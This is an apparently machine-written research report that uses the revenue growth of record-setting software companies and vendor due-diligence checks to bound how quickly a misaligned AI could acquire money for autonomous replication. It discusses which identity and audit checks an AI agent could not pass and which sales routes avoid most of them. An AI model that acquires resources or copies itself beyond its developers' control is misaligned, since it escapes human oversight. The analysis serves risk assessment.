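# Revenue growth of the fastest-growing companies as an upper limit on how fast an AI could gather resources

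## The question and the measures of growth

The fastest-growing companies on record offer one way to estimate how quickly an artificial intelligence (AI) system acting for itself could go from almost nothing to large sums of money. These companies took months or years to reach hundreds of millions of dollars in annual sales, even with skilled staff, willing investors and a registered business. An AI without those advantages, the reasoning goes, would need at least as long, so the companies' growth would set an upper limit on the AI's speed.

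People who work on AI safety usually ask the question about a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Money matters here mostly because it buys computing power, and computing power runs more AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, built this link into a definition. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, described a cluster of abilities that they called autonomous replication and adaptation. A system has it to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

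- make money, for instance through freelance work or cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on new machines, and improve itself;
- notice when a strategy fails and adopt another.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escape from the developer's control off the list, because somebody might leak or steal the weights and they wanted a threshold that would still be useful in that case. They worried that, after escape, copies of such a system could spend their earnings on more copies, faster computation and perhaps the training of more capable successors. Anyone trying to bound the risk would therefore have to consider years of running time and thousands or millions of copies.

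For the same paper, Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from GPT-4 and an early Claude model and gave them twelve tasks, all of which they considered easier than replication in the wild. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. One agent, told to obtain a particular student's password with a phishing email, researched a different person with the same name. These results are now out of date, but the paper's definition is one that AI developers have taken up. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each adopted a version of it for testing their own models.

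*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an agent that earns money, pays for its own hosting, and saves. Once its savings exceed the cost of setting up another copy, it rents a machine and starts one. Speed matters because how soon and how often the agent can copy itself depends on how fast it earns. A process that takes years also gives developers, banks and police far more time to notice than one that takes weeks.

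*Self-Sovereign Agent* treats all this as an emerging possibility, so such agents have no track record. This report therefore turns to a reference class, a set of past cases used to judge how likely or how fast a new case will be. Companies are an obvious candidate because many start with next to nothing, they try hard to grow, and investors and journalists closely watch whichever is growing fastest.

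### The inference in four premises

To get from "no company grew faster than this" to "no AI could get rich faster than this", one has to assume four things.

1. The companies had conditions at least as good as the AI would have. They could call on employees, investors, trusting customers and legal standing; the AI would have less of these and nothing that makes up for the lack.
2. The sample contains the fastest feasible growth. No business could have grown faster than the record-holders did.
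3. Revenue is at least as large as retained resources, the money and assets a company can still direct after paying its costs and setting aside what it owes. Sales then cap what the company could have put to some other use.
4. Lawful trade is the fastest route. Theft, fraud, speculation and raising money from investors would all take the AI at least as long.

Suppose the fastest company on record took 18 months from its founding to bring in a total of $100 million. An AI starting from nothing would then need at least 18 months to hold $100 million of its own, if four premises are true: trade is the AI's best route, no trader is faster than the record-holder, the AI trades under conditions no better than the record-holder's, and the record-holder kept no more than it brought in. If any of them is false, the conclusion does not follow. The histories of eight companies, including the video-calling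 service Zoom and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, provide evidence for judging the premises.

### What the figures measure

Founders and reporters describe growth with several measures that sound alike but can differ widely for the same company. Take an invented company, Tern, which sells bookkeeping software by subscription and opened on 1 January. In its first year it delivered $2 million worth of service, all of which its customers paid for. December accounted for $300,000 of this, with $275,000 from subscriptions and $25,000 from one-off set-up fees. Over the year, servers, payment fees and customer support cost $800,000, and developers, marketing and rent cost $900,000. Some customers also paid a total of $150,000 in advance for the next year's service. Tern therefore ended the year with $450,000 in the bank, and it owed $100,000 in tax.

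| Measure | Meaning | Tern |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised revenue | Sales counted under accounting rules for goods or services already delivered in a period | $2 million for the year |
| Run rate | Revenue of a recent short period, usually a month, scaled up to a year | $300,000 × 12 = $3.6 million |
| Annual recurring revenue (ARR) | Yearly value of subscriptions in force on a given day | $275,000 × 12 = $3.3 million |
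| Gross margin | Share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the product | ($2 million − $800,000) ÷ $2 million = 60% |
| Retained resources | Money and assets the company can still direct after paying its costs and setting aside what it owes | $450,000 − $150,000 − $100,000 = $200,000 |

A news story about Tern would probably lead with the $3.6 million. That is eighteen times what Tern could spend as it pleased.

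Recognised revenue is the most conservative of the sales figures. Metabase's *Data and Business Intelligence Glossary Terms* explains that it builds up only as the supplier delivers the service, so a $120,000 annual contract adds $120,000 to ARR on the day the customer signs but only $10,000 a month to revenue. Companies still have some choice in how they count revenue. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), when customers buy access to an AI model through a cloud provider, OpenAI books only the share that the provider passes on, while Anthropic books the full price. The same purchase would therefore add more to Anthropic's reported revenue than to OpenAI's.

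A run rate depends heavily on the period used to calculate it. Stripe's *Revenue run rate 101* gives an example based on a quarter, in which $1 million of revenue becomes $4 million a year. OpenAI multiplies four weeks of revenue by 13, according to The Information. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, then adds a month of subscriptions multiplied by 12. That formula comes from an unnamed source in a Reuters Breakingviews column, which Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes on his website.

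Huxiu's *ARR真的是大模型企业的黄金指标吗？* ("Is ARR really the golden metric for model companies?", 2026) traces the annualised revenue of more than $800 million given by MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, to one week in August multiplied by 52. That implies about $67 million a month, but MiniMax recognised an average of about $19 million a month in the first half of the year. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, gave two figures for the end of August: about $1.6 billion from the whole month times 12, and more than $2 billion from its last week times 52. Using a week instead of a month raised the result by at least a quarter.

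Such a gap can arise without any trickery, because when sales are climbing steeply, recent weeks really are much better than the average of the past year. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic had preliminary revenue of more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which would make $46 billion over four such quarters, and a run rate above $65 billion. The run rate dates from the end of July, and The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue run rate tops $65bn* describes it as a snapshot based on the assumption that the pace of a short window will hold for twelve months.

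Sometimes there is good reason to doubt that revenue will continue at the annualised rate. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that OpenAI's advertising business had a run rate of $2 billion before the 2026 holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a day of heavy online shopping. A single customer's mistake can also inflate a run rate. An AI consultant told Axios that an unnamed client had spent half a billion dollars in a month after failing to limit its employees' use of Claude. Willison (2026) calculated in a separate post that this bill, multiplied by 12, adds $6 billion to the annualised total.

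ARR should be steadier because it excludes one-off sales. According to Huxiu, it is a sensible guide to the year ahead when customers keep renewing, switching suppliers is expensive for them, and serving one more customer costs the seller almost nothing. Companies that charge for each request to an AI model meet these conditions poorly. Their customers can move to a cheaper model without waiting for a contract to end, and every request uses computing power the seller must pay for.

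The label has spread to such companies anyway. Intelligize's *CrowdStrike's Woes Highlight Concerns About Bespoke Accounting Metric* notes that ARR has no common definition, and Stripe's *What is annualized run rate (ARR)?* uses the abbreviation for both "annualized run rate" and annual recurring revenue. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* refers to Anthropic's $65 billion as ARR and, a few sentences later, as a run rate. Some start-ups may also count contracts that have yet to produce any sales. Chang (2026), in *AI startups face scrutiny over revenue metrics used to promote rapid growth*, reports that founders and investors are asking whether companies clearly separate such contracts from active business. An ARR figure in a press report is best read as a run rate unless there is evidence that it covers only subscriptions in force.

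None of the sales measures takes costs into account. Huxiu puts the gross margins of model companies at only 20% to 30%. At a margin of 25%, Tern's $2 million in revenue would leave $500,000 to cover $900,000 in spending on developers, marketing and rent. Its revenue, run rate and ARR would be the same as before, but it would have lost $400,000 over the year. Working out how much money a company kept therefore requires its costs as well as its ARR. Money from investors also adds to retained resources, but it doesn't count as revenue.

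### Doubling time

Dollar gains are a poor way to compare a company with ten customers and a company with ten million. Doubling time, the time revenue takes to double at its current rate of growth, puts them on one scale. If revenue grows at a steady rate from R0 to R1 over a period t, and T is the doubling time, then R1 = R0 × 2^(t/T). Solving for T gives

T = t × ln 2 / ln(R1/R0)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a company whose run rate goes from $1 million to $100 million in 12 months. The ratio R1/R0 is 100, ln 100 is about 4.61 and ln 2 about 0.693, so T is 365 × 0.693 / 4.61, or about 55 days. The company doubled between six and seven times in the year.

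The doubling time depends heavily on the starting revenue. A company that began the same year at $100,000 and also finished at $100 million doubled about every 37 days, while one that began at $10 million doubled about every 110 days. For a company that starts from zero, the formula doesn't work until there is a first sale. This matters for an AI that begins with almost no money, because very short doubling times are easiest to achieve when the sums are tiny and much harder to keep up as they grow. You and Bye call it extremely rare for a technology company with more than $1 billion in revenue to more than double its revenue in a year.

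The faster a company grows, the more its run rate also exceeds its sales over the previous 12 months. If a company's run rate grows at a constant percentage rate from $1 million to $100 million in a year, its sales for that year are ($100 million − $1 million) / ln 100, or about $21.5 million. Under the third premise, the cap on what the company could have kept by the end of the year therefore starts from $21.5 million, not the $100 million run rate.

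### Staff, reputation, legal identity and capital

The premise about conditions depends on what each company had to work with, and four things matter in every case. Staff is the easiest to count. It includes everyone who built the product, sold it or dealt with customers while revenue was climbing, even if they worked for outside firms.

Reputation is harder to measure. It affects who will buy from a newcomer and how long they take to decide. Someone paying for a cheap subscription by card may check very little, but large businesses often vet a supplier before buying from it, a process called vendor due diligence.

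A business's legal identity is the registered company and the accountable people through which it signs contracts, banks, pays tax and answers lawsuits. For example, the front page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, lists a state of incorporation (Delaware), a tax number, a street address, two named executives and an agent for service, the person who accepts legal papers on the company's behalf. An AI agent has no such identity of its own. *Self-Sovereign Agent* therefore expects an AI agent to have serious trouble with ordinary banks, and describes one that holds cryptocurrency and pays for its computing directly with it.

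Finally, capital lets a company spend money before earning it, and the amount raised can exceed the company's sales. In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion in a single funding round. Willison highlighted the revenue run rate given in the same announcement, $47 billion.

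## Time to $100 million in annual revenue across generations of software companies

Between 2016 and 2025, the record time for a software company to reach $100 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR) fell from two and a half years to eight months. Start-ups boast about reaching the milestone. According to TechCrunch's *About that Deel ARR number* (2022), they like to add themselves to a chart by the investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners of companies that reached $100 million quickly.

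| Company and product | Passed $100 million | Headline time | Start of the clock | Measure | Time from the company's start or first release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack, workplace messaging | Summer 2016 | 2.5 years | Product launch | ARR | At least 2.5 years |
| Deel, hiring and payroll abroad | By March 2022 | 20 months | $1 million of ARR | ARR | About 3 years |
| Wiz, cloud security | About July 2022 | 18 months | $1 million of ARR | ARR | Just over 2 years |
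| Cursor, AI code editor | By February 2025 | 12 months | $1 million of ARR | ARR | About 3 years |
| Lovable, AI app builder | July 2025 | 8 months | Relaunch in November 2024 | ARR | 25 months |

Slack's figure comes from *Growing As Fast As Slack*, an article by the venture capital firm Index Ventures, which called Slack the fastest-growing seller of business software it knew of. The article also discusses the file-sharing company Dropbox, so Dropbox presumably took longer than two and a half years.

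None of the five figures is recognised revenue, and outsiders have little to check them against. TechCrunch called Deel's ARR "self-described" and got only vague answers when it asked the company about the number. Deel's announcements are consistent with one another, though. Its chief executive said that ARR grew from about $4 million at the start of 2021 to $50 million in December, which means it doubled roughly every three months. The company's reported growth from $1 million to $100 million in 20 months implies almost the same pace.

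A company that reaches $100 million in ARR sooner also brings in less money along the way. If ARR grows at a constant percentage rate from $1 million to $100 million, the company delivers about $32 million worth of service if the growth takes 18 months, but only about $14 million if it takes eight. Cash can arrive sooner because some customers pay in advance, but when Lovable announced $100 million, it had probably sold less in total than Wiz had at the same milestone.

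### Where the clock starts

Deel, Wiz and Cursor all count their time to $100 million from $1 million of ARR, which leaves out the time it takes to build a product and find the first customers. Moore and Andrusko (2025), in *What "Working" Means in the Era of AI Apps*, give $1 million of ARR in the first 12 months as a common benchmark for the best business-software start-ups before the AI boom. But UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, took ten years to reach its first $1 million, according to SaaStr's *Plenty of decacorns were late bloomers*, and then grew extremely quickly. An AI that begins with nothing would also have to build a product and find its first customers.

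It is less clear when Lovable's eight months began. Tech.eu's *Lovable becomes fastest software company ever to reach $100M ARR* (2025) gives no starting point. Silicon Canals describes the record as growth from $1 million to $100 million, the same range used for Wiz. But eight months is also the time from November 2024, when the company relaunched an earlier product, GPT Engineer, as Lovable, to the $100 million mark.

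Both descriptions could be roughly right. The research firm Sacra estimates that Lovable had $7 million of ARR by the end of 2024, so it must have passed $1 million before then. Lovable therefore took at least six and a half months to grow from $1 million to the $100 million it announced on 23 July 2025, and about eight months if it reached the first million soon after the relaunch. However, GPT Engineer had existed as an open-source project since June 2023, and counting from then, Lovable took 25 months.

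The ranking changes a lot when time is measured from each company's beginning. Wiz's chief executive writes in *$100M ARR in 18 months* that the team started the company just over two years earlier, which puts it about level with Lovable. Cursor drops from second place to roughly level with Deel, whose founders started it in early 2019. The comparison is still rough, because Lovable's date is the first release of some code and the other dates are closer to when the companies were founded, but most of the gap between Lovable's eight months and Wiz's 18 disappears.

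Sources give at least two different times for Cursor alone. The payments company Stripe (2025) wrote in its annual letter that Cursor took three years to pass $100 million in recurring revenue, presumably counting from Cursor's founding. Moore and Andrusko cite Cursor's own report of $100 million in its first year.

Retellings add to the confusion about when the count starts. SaaStr's *10 Things Deel Did to Get from $1M to $100M ARR* correctly counts Deel's 20 months from its first $1 million of ARR, while Sacra told its newsletter readers that Deel reached $100 million 20 months after launching. Sacra's version can't be right, because Deel had to launch before it could reach $1 million.

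The most generous starting date for measuring growth is the one used for Replit, a maker of developer tools that changed its product and pricing when AI coding agents became popular. In Stripe's *Inside the AI economy* (2026), a Stripe executive described Replit as almost a decade old and, moments later, as aiming for $1 billion of ARR "in Year 1".

### What broader samples show

Most successful software companies take years longer than the record-holders to reach $100 million of ARR. Bessemer Venture Partners publishes the Cloud 100, an annual ranking of the top private cloud-software companies, with Forbes and Salesforce Ventures. According to Bessemer's *The Cloud 100 Benchmarks Report 2025* (2025), companies on the first list, in 2016, had taken an average of ten years to reach that level. The average fell to 7.5 years for the 2025 list, and was 5.7 years for the AI companies on it. Even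 among these top companies, the 2025 average was about eleven times Lovable's eight months, or three and a half times its 25 months.

Growth rates tell a similar story. D'Onofrio and Ding, in *Scaling to $100 Million*, averaged a decade of data from Bessemer's own investments:

| ARR | Average growth per year | Time to cross the band at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $10 million | 200% | 2.1 years |
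| $10 million to $25 million | 115% | 1.2 years |
| $25 million to $50 million | 95% | 1.0 years |
| $50 million to $100 million | 60% | 1.5 years |

The times in the last column are calculated from the growth rates and add up to about 5.8 years for companies that a large venture capital firm had already picked out as promising. Wiz achieved the same growth in a year and a half.

Recent AI start-ups grow faster, at least the ones investors choose to write about. *State of AI* (Dholakia, Droesch and colleagues, 2025), also from Bessemer, divides them into two groups. "Supernovas" reach $100 million of ARR in about a year and a half, averaging $40 million in their first year and $125 million in their second. "Shooting stars" take four years, starting from $3 million in their first. The report counts years from when a company begins to sell, which again leaves out the time spent building the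 product.

The sample covers only 20 start-ups, ten of them supernovas, and it includes Cursor, according to *The State of AI 2025* (Bennett, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), a fuller account of the same research. The supernovas had an average gross margin of only about 25%, compared with about 60% for the shooting stars. Bennett and colleagues also warn that customers who sign up quickly may leave just as quickly, which makes the supernovas' ARR a weaker guide to their future sales.

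Stripe has broader data, because it processes payments for a large share of new internet businesses. Its letter of February 2025 compares the top 100 AI companies by revenue on its system in 2024 with the top 100 subscription-software companies in 2018. The AI companies took a median of 24 months to reach $5 million in annual revenue, and the older group took 37. TBPN Digest's *Stripe data shows AI companies reaching $100M ARR in 24 months* (2025) gives the milestone as $100 million, but the chart in Stripe's letter stops at $5 million. FF News, a financial trade publication, correctly reported $5 million.

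The mistake makes the typical company look twenty times bigger than it was. The chart actually shows that half of the 100 highest-earning AI companies on Stripe took two years or more to reach $5 million of annualised revenue. Lovable had an estimated $7 million within two months of its relaunch.

Stripe was a much larger company in 2024 than in 2018, so making its top 100 was probably harder, which may explain some of the 13-month gap between the two groups. Wing VC's *AI growing faster than SaaS* cites a second Stripe comparison, from the Financial Times, between the 100 fastest-growing AI customers and 100 of the most promising software companies of 2018. The AI group took a median of 11 months from first sale to reach $1 million of annualised revenue, and the software group took nearly 15. The AI companies then grew from $1 million to $30 million about five times as fast. AI companies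 grew faster in both comparisons, although choosing companies because they are growing fast will itself produce fast growth figures.

Growth has sped up since then. Stripe reports that businesses joining it in 2025 grew about 50% faster than those joining in 2024, and that twice as many companies reached $10 million of ARR within three months of launch. According to Stripe's 2026 talk, revenue at the top AI companies grew 120% in 2025 and at an annual rate of 175% in early 2026, which doubles revenue about every eight months. If Lovable started at $1 million, its revenue doubled about every five weeks on the way to $100 million.

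### From $100 million to $1 billion and beyond

Lovable was the fastest company to reach $100 million but has not been the fastest to reach $1 billion. It took about four months to double from $100 million to $200 million. Sacra puts it at $500 million in May 2026 and $600 million in September, 22 months after its relaunch. At that pace, doubling would take about 15 months.

Cursor announced a $1 billion run rate in under two years, according to Stripe, and $2 billion three months later. If those two years also count from $1 million of ARR, Cursor took 12 months to grow from $1 million to $100 million and up to 12 more to reach $1 billion. Its average doubling time would then have been about 55 days in the first period and at most 110 in the second. Stripe says Anthropic also took two years to reach $1 billion, but counts from zero revenue in January 2023.

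Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, and Higgsfield, which sells AI video tools, also belong in this group. Cognition reached $1 billion in September 2026, and Higgsfield reportedly took 18 months. Higgsfield's time would beat Cursor's if both were measured from the same starting point, but Cursor's time to $100 million is either one year or three, depending on the source. A difference of a few months is therefore too small to show which company was faster.

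The fastest growth on record is much slower for larger companies. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, searched for companies that had gone from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue. The fastest took seven years, doubling its revenue about every 25 months. A company of that size can run short of customers, factories or staff in ways that a company with $1 million in sales does not.

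This older record already looks likely to fall. According to Stripe, Anthropic's run rate was $1 billion at the start of 2025, and Axios put it above $65 billion at the end of July 2026. It doubled roughly every three months, while the fastest earlier company at those sizes doubled every two years. A run rate overstates a year's sales when growth is this fast, but hardly by enough to explain the difference. Anyone who used Epoch's seven years as an upper limit on growth in 2025 would have been badly wrong within about a year.

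### Survivor selection

All these figures leave out companies that tried and failed. Suppose 10,000 start-ups open in the same year. One reaches $100 million of ARR in 12 months, nine take seven years, and the rest never get there. The record is 12 months and the average among the successful companies is 6.4 years, but neither number reflects the one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching $100 million at all.

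The Bessemer and Stripe samples have the same gap to varying degrees. D'Onofrio and Ding acknowledge some selection bias among their larger companies, because only the most successful ones get that big. The Cloud 100 includes only successful companies by design, and Bennett and colleagues chose their 20 start-ups for their exceptionally fast growth. Even Stripe's medians describe a top 100. Standard Metrics' *2025 Year in Review* (2026) has a wider sample, with five years of accounts from more than 10,000 private companies, compared with the five companies in the table at the start of this section.

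The averages also make newer companies look faster, because they include only companies that have already reached $100 million. An AI company founded in 2022 could count towards a 2025 average only if it reached $100 million within three years, while slower companies founded at the same time would be left out. Because many AI companies are new, this may explain part of the gap between their average of 5.7 years and the 7.5 years for the Cloud 100 as a whole. The gap should shrink as the slower AI companies reach $100 million, unless they fail first.

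Leaving failures out of the record doesn't affect an upper limit on speed, which depends only on the fastest case. But it would make an estimate of how an ordinary attempt would go far too optimistic.

For that second purpose, the more serious omission is companies that grew quickly without publicizing it. Start-ups announce their ARR to attract investors, customers and recruits. A profitable business that needs none of these has little reason to publish its sales, and one that doesn't sell subscriptions may have no ARR to publish. Some companies may therefore have grown faster than any on record.

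## Wiz: selling to large companies that vet their suppliers

Wiz was for a time the fastest company to reach $100 million of annual recurring revenue, which it did by selling expensive security software to some of the largest companies in the world. Such companies vet a supplier closely before giving it access to their systems, so Wiz's history gives some idea of what a new company needs besides a good product.

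### What Wiz sold

Large companies rent much of their computing from cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. One wrong setting among thousands of rented machines and databases can expose private data to the internet. Many older security tools required the customer to install a small program on every machine. Wiz's customers instead gave the company credentials for their cloud accounts. Its software then read the configuration through the cloud provider's interfaces and mapped how everything connected.

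The map let Wiz rank problems by how dangerous they were in combination. A server with a known flaw is a minor worry if nobody outside can reach it, but an urgent one if it can be reached from the internet and stores a password to the customer database. The product was also quick to try. *The Wizard of Wiz* (Konrad, 2023) reports that Costco had it running across all its internal applications and databases within a day.

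Wiz needed few customers because each one paid a lot. Sacra's *Wiz hit $100M ARR in 18 months* estimates that Wiz had $396 million of annual recurring revenue (ARR) from about 800 customers in April 2024, or roughly $495,000 each. At that price, a company needs 202 customers to reach $100 million of ARR, compared with about 417,000 if it sells $20 monthly subscriptions. Wiz's contracts were probably smaller in 2022, but it reported having hundreds of customers when it announced that it had reached $100 million, so they must have paid more than $100,000 on average. They included over a quarter of the Fortune 100, the American companies with the highest revenue.

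Konrad also reports that Wiz forecast $8 million of revenue for its first year and got $42 million. The larger figure is probably ARR or signed contracts. If ARR grew at a constant percentage rate from $1 million in February 2021 to $100 million in July 2022, Wiz would have delivered only about $7 million worth of service in the first 12 months.

Wiz needed many people to do all this. It grew from 40 employees at the start of 2021 to 480 by August 2022, according to Calcalist's *Wiz sets sights on $1 billion in revenue*.

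### What the founders brought

Wiz's four founders, Assaf Rappaport, Yinon Costica, Ami Luttwak and Roy Reznik, met during military service in Israel. Before Wiz, they worked together at Adallom, a security start-up that Microsoft bought in 2015. Wiz gives the price as $320 million. One source told Fortune (2015) that it was $250 million, rising to $320 million if Adallom met certain targets, while another said $250 million was the full amount. The founders then spent about five years at Microsoft, where they led its cloud security group and learned how large companies buy software.

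The founders raised money on this record before they had a product. Sequoia, a venture capital firm that had backed Adallom, led Wiz's first funding round in early 2020 together with Cyberstarts, a fund that specialises in security start-ups. Leone of Sequoia writes in *Wiz and Google* that the founders did not yet know exactly what they would build. Konrad says this first round was $20 million and that a second, of $80 million, followed almost immediately. In December 2020 Wiz (2020) announced the combined $100 million as a single round, and four investors joined its board.

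Wiz therefore had $100 million from investors about two months before it had $1 million of ARR. When ARR reached $100 million, about 19 months after the announcement, Wiz had raised $600 million but had probably delivered only about $32 million worth of service. The founders got control of $100 million far faster by persuading investors than they could have by selling software, which counts against the premise that lawful trade is the fastest route. But an AI with no track record would be unlikely to get the same offer, and the money came with directors who could watch how Wiz spent it.

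The founders' contacts also helped them find customers. Lev-Ram (2025), in *Inside the cybersecurity boom, strong team, and bold gamble that helped Wiz*, describes how a partner at Index Ventures, another investor, introduced the founders to Stephen Ward, then Home Depot's security chief, in the autumn of 2020. Ward told them their first product, a tool for securing cloud networks, was a bad idea, and explained what he needed instead. They came back with a broader product, and he bought it. Ward later invested in Wiz.

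Rappaport kept a list of target customers, the "Wiz 100", and asked his investors for introductions. Leone told Lev-Ram that no chief executive had ever asked him for more. Howard Schultz, the former head of Starbucks and an investor in Wiz, got a list of ten chief executives to approach. But the founders' reputation had limits. Rappaport recalled in 2024 that nobody picked up the phone at first (Fortune, 2024).

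### How much the connections explain

The sale to Microsoft, the funding rounds and the names of many customers are well documented. The reasons for Wiz's growth are less certain, because most explanations come from people who owned part of the company. Wardi (2022), in *Wiz Hits $100M ARR in Just 18 Months*, credits the product, the pace of improvement and the team. He works for Insight Partners, which had invested in Wiz.

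Wiz's rivals offer a rough comparison. Orca sold a similar product that also needed no installation, and Lacework had found cloud security customers before Wiz did. Both were well funded. Konrad reports that Lacework raised $1.3 billion in 2021 alone, more than twice what Wiz had raised by the time it reached $100 million of ARR. All three were selling while the pandemic pushed companies to move more of their work to the cloud. Capital, a good design and fortunate timing were therefore not enough to produce Wiz's growth, which leaves a larger role for the founders' experience and connections. Wiz may also simply have had the better product.

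Some of those connections have drawn criticism. Gili Raanan, the founder of Cyberstarts, gave security chiefs at large companies a share of his fund's profits for advising its start-ups. Calcalist's *The Gili Ra’anan model* describes a spreadsheet of 82 security chiefs with their holdings and payments, and finds that some advisers worked for customers of the fund's companies. The article's most prominent example is Colgate-Palmolive, a Wiz customer. Several recipients told the newspaper they understood that purchases counted towards their reward. Raanan denies this and says no security chief was ever paid for buying a product. He suspended the payments in June 2024, according to Calcalist's *Gili Raanan’s Sunrise payments model suspended as CISOs question ethics*.

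The programme can't account for most of Wiz's sales. If all 82 advisers' employers had bought Wiz's software at the average 2024 price, they would have contributed about $41 million of its $396 million in sales. When Konrad asked about conflicts of interest in 2023, Rappaport joked that he wished he had enough friends to bring in $200 million. But the programme could have mattered a lot at the start, when all of a start-up's revenue comes from a handful of purchases and those purchases help it raise the next round.

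### What a large buyer checks

American bank regulators have published one of the fullest descriptions of vendor due diligence. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final guidance on third-party risk management* (2023) announced joint guidance from three regulators on how banks should choose and supervise outside suppliers. The guidance came out a year after Wiz reached $100 million of ARR and applies only to banks, but large companies in other industries ask suppliers for many of the same things.

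A buyer normally begins by checking who the supplier is. According to the website of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three regulators, this includes checking who owns the company and whether it has any licences it needs. The buyer's accounts department will usually want a tax number and bank details too. The bank then checks whether the company or any of its owners is under American sanctions.

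The buyer then asks whether the supplier can do the job and stay in business. The regulators suggest looking at audited accounts, pending lawsuits, previous experience and the backgrounds of key staff.

For software, the security review is often the most detailed part of the vetting. The supplier typically fills in a questionnaire about things like who can see customer data, how employees log in and what happens after a break-in. Because the supplier provides these answers itself, buyers also look for independent evidence, usually a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, in which an outside accounting firm gives its opinion on how the supplier protects data. A Type 1 report covers the design of the protections on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months, so a brand-new company can't have one.

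The buyer may also ask for proof of insurance against negligence, dishonesty or loss of data. The two sides then negotiate a contract, which can give the buyer the right to audit the supplier, set a deadline for reporting break-ins and make the supplier pay for damage it causes. After signing, the buyer keeps reviewing the supplier, for instance by asking for new audit reports and for notice of any change in ownership or key staff.

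| Check | What the supplier must have | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Registration, ownership and tax | A registered company with identifiable owners | Whether the product is any good |
| Sanctions | A company and owners whose names the buyer can look up | Misconduct that has not led to sanctions |
| Finances and experience | Accounts, preferably audited, and some history | Changes since the last accounts |
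| Key staff | Real people with backgrounds to examine | How they will behave in future |
| Security questionnaire | Written answers | Differences between the answers and daily practice |
| SOC 2 report | A document, though the auditor needs a company to examine and managers who answer for it | Systems outside the audit, and later changes |
| Insurance | A company that an insurer will cover | Losses above the policy's limit |
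| Contract | A company that the buyer can sue and a person with authority to sign | Damage the supplier can't afford to pay for |
| Continued review | Up-to-date documents and someone who responds to problems | Anything that goes wrong between reviews |

Only the questionnaire can be completed with documents alone. An AI agent could write the answers, but it couldn't own a company, pass a background check or be sued. So, as the first premise assumes, Wiz was in a better position to make this kind of sale than an AI acting alone would be.

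The founders' reputation could not formally replace these checks, since the regulators warn that prior knowledge of a supplier is not an adequate substitute for due diligence. If a supplier lacks a long history, they say, a bank can look for other information, add safeguards or choose another supplier. A founder's record probably helps most in this case, because it gives the buyer other information to consider and a reason to make the extra effort.

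### How long the checks take

By December 2020, nine months after its founders wrote their first line of code, Wiz had paying customers in the Fortune 100. In those nine months, Wiz built the product, and at least one very large company met the founders, completed whatever checks it required and paid. Nine months is therefore an upper limit on how long Wiz's first checks took. Costco's one day is the time it took to set up the software, so it doesn't show how long the checks took.

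Vetting that takes several months per customer slows growth less than it might seem to, because many buyers can review the same supplier at once, and the supplier can reuse its audit report and many of its answers. The checks delay the first sales most. After that, the pace depends more on how many salespeople, lawyers and security specialists the supplier has to deal with buyers, which is one reason Wiz hired so quickly.

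Young companies may still lose some sales because they lack the right paperwork. Constantin (2026), in *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing*, describes a New York advertising campaign aimed at start-ups that don't have the SOC 2 report a potential customer has just asked for. Scytale, which ran the campaign, sells help with compliance, so the campaign is weak evidence of how many deals start-ups lose this way.

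### Disputed audit reports

A dispute in 2026 raised doubts about how reliable some SOC 2 reports are. An anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that sells software for preparing compliance reports, of fabricating evidence and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper scrutiny, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Inc. reports that Delve was also accused of producing identical reports for different clients.

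Delve denies the accusations and says that the similarities come from standard industry templates. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had accepted Delve, dropped the company. Inc. names Lovable among the clients that were leaving Delve, but Infinity Compliance reports that Lovable says it is not a Delve customer.

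If the allegations are true, some buyers accepted suppliers based on audits that were never properly done. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, argues that there is a wider gap between what these reports state and what suppliers do. He runs a company that helps businesses review their suppliers, so he benefits if buyers lose faith in the reports. Still, the case is a reason not to judge how strict the checks are by the list of required documents. However, a bad audit report leaves the other checks in place. The buyer still knows which company it signed with, and IANS notes that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be liable too.

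### Sales that avoid most of the checks

Vendor due diligence would do little to limit an AI's income if the AI could sell software without going through it. Many sales, such as cheap subscriptions paid for by card, avoid most of these checks. Lovable grew faster than Wiz with a product that people can buy for themselves. The bank regulators also accept that a low-risk supplier needs less scrutiny than one that supports critical work.

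Cloud marketplaces remove some of the work even for large contracts. A company that already buys computing from Amazon, for example, can buy another firm's software through Amazon's marketplace and pay for it on the same bill. It doesn't have to set up a new supplier in its payment system, and it may be able to use standard contract terms. But the security risk is the same however the customer pays. Wiz's customers gave it access to their cloud accounts, and a careful buyer would still want to review that access. Similarly, the regulators let a bank use supplier assessments that several banks share, but the bank remains responsible for its own suppliers and has to judge whether the results fit its situation.

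Both routes still require a legal identity. Card processors and marketplaces generally check a seller's registration, bank account and tax details before paying out. But the seller goes through this once, rather than once for every large customer. An AI that couldn't pass a big company's review might still sell small subscriptions if a registered business took the payments. It would then need hundreds of thousands of customers to match what Wiz earned from a few hundred.

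## Zoom: growth from a sudden jump in demand

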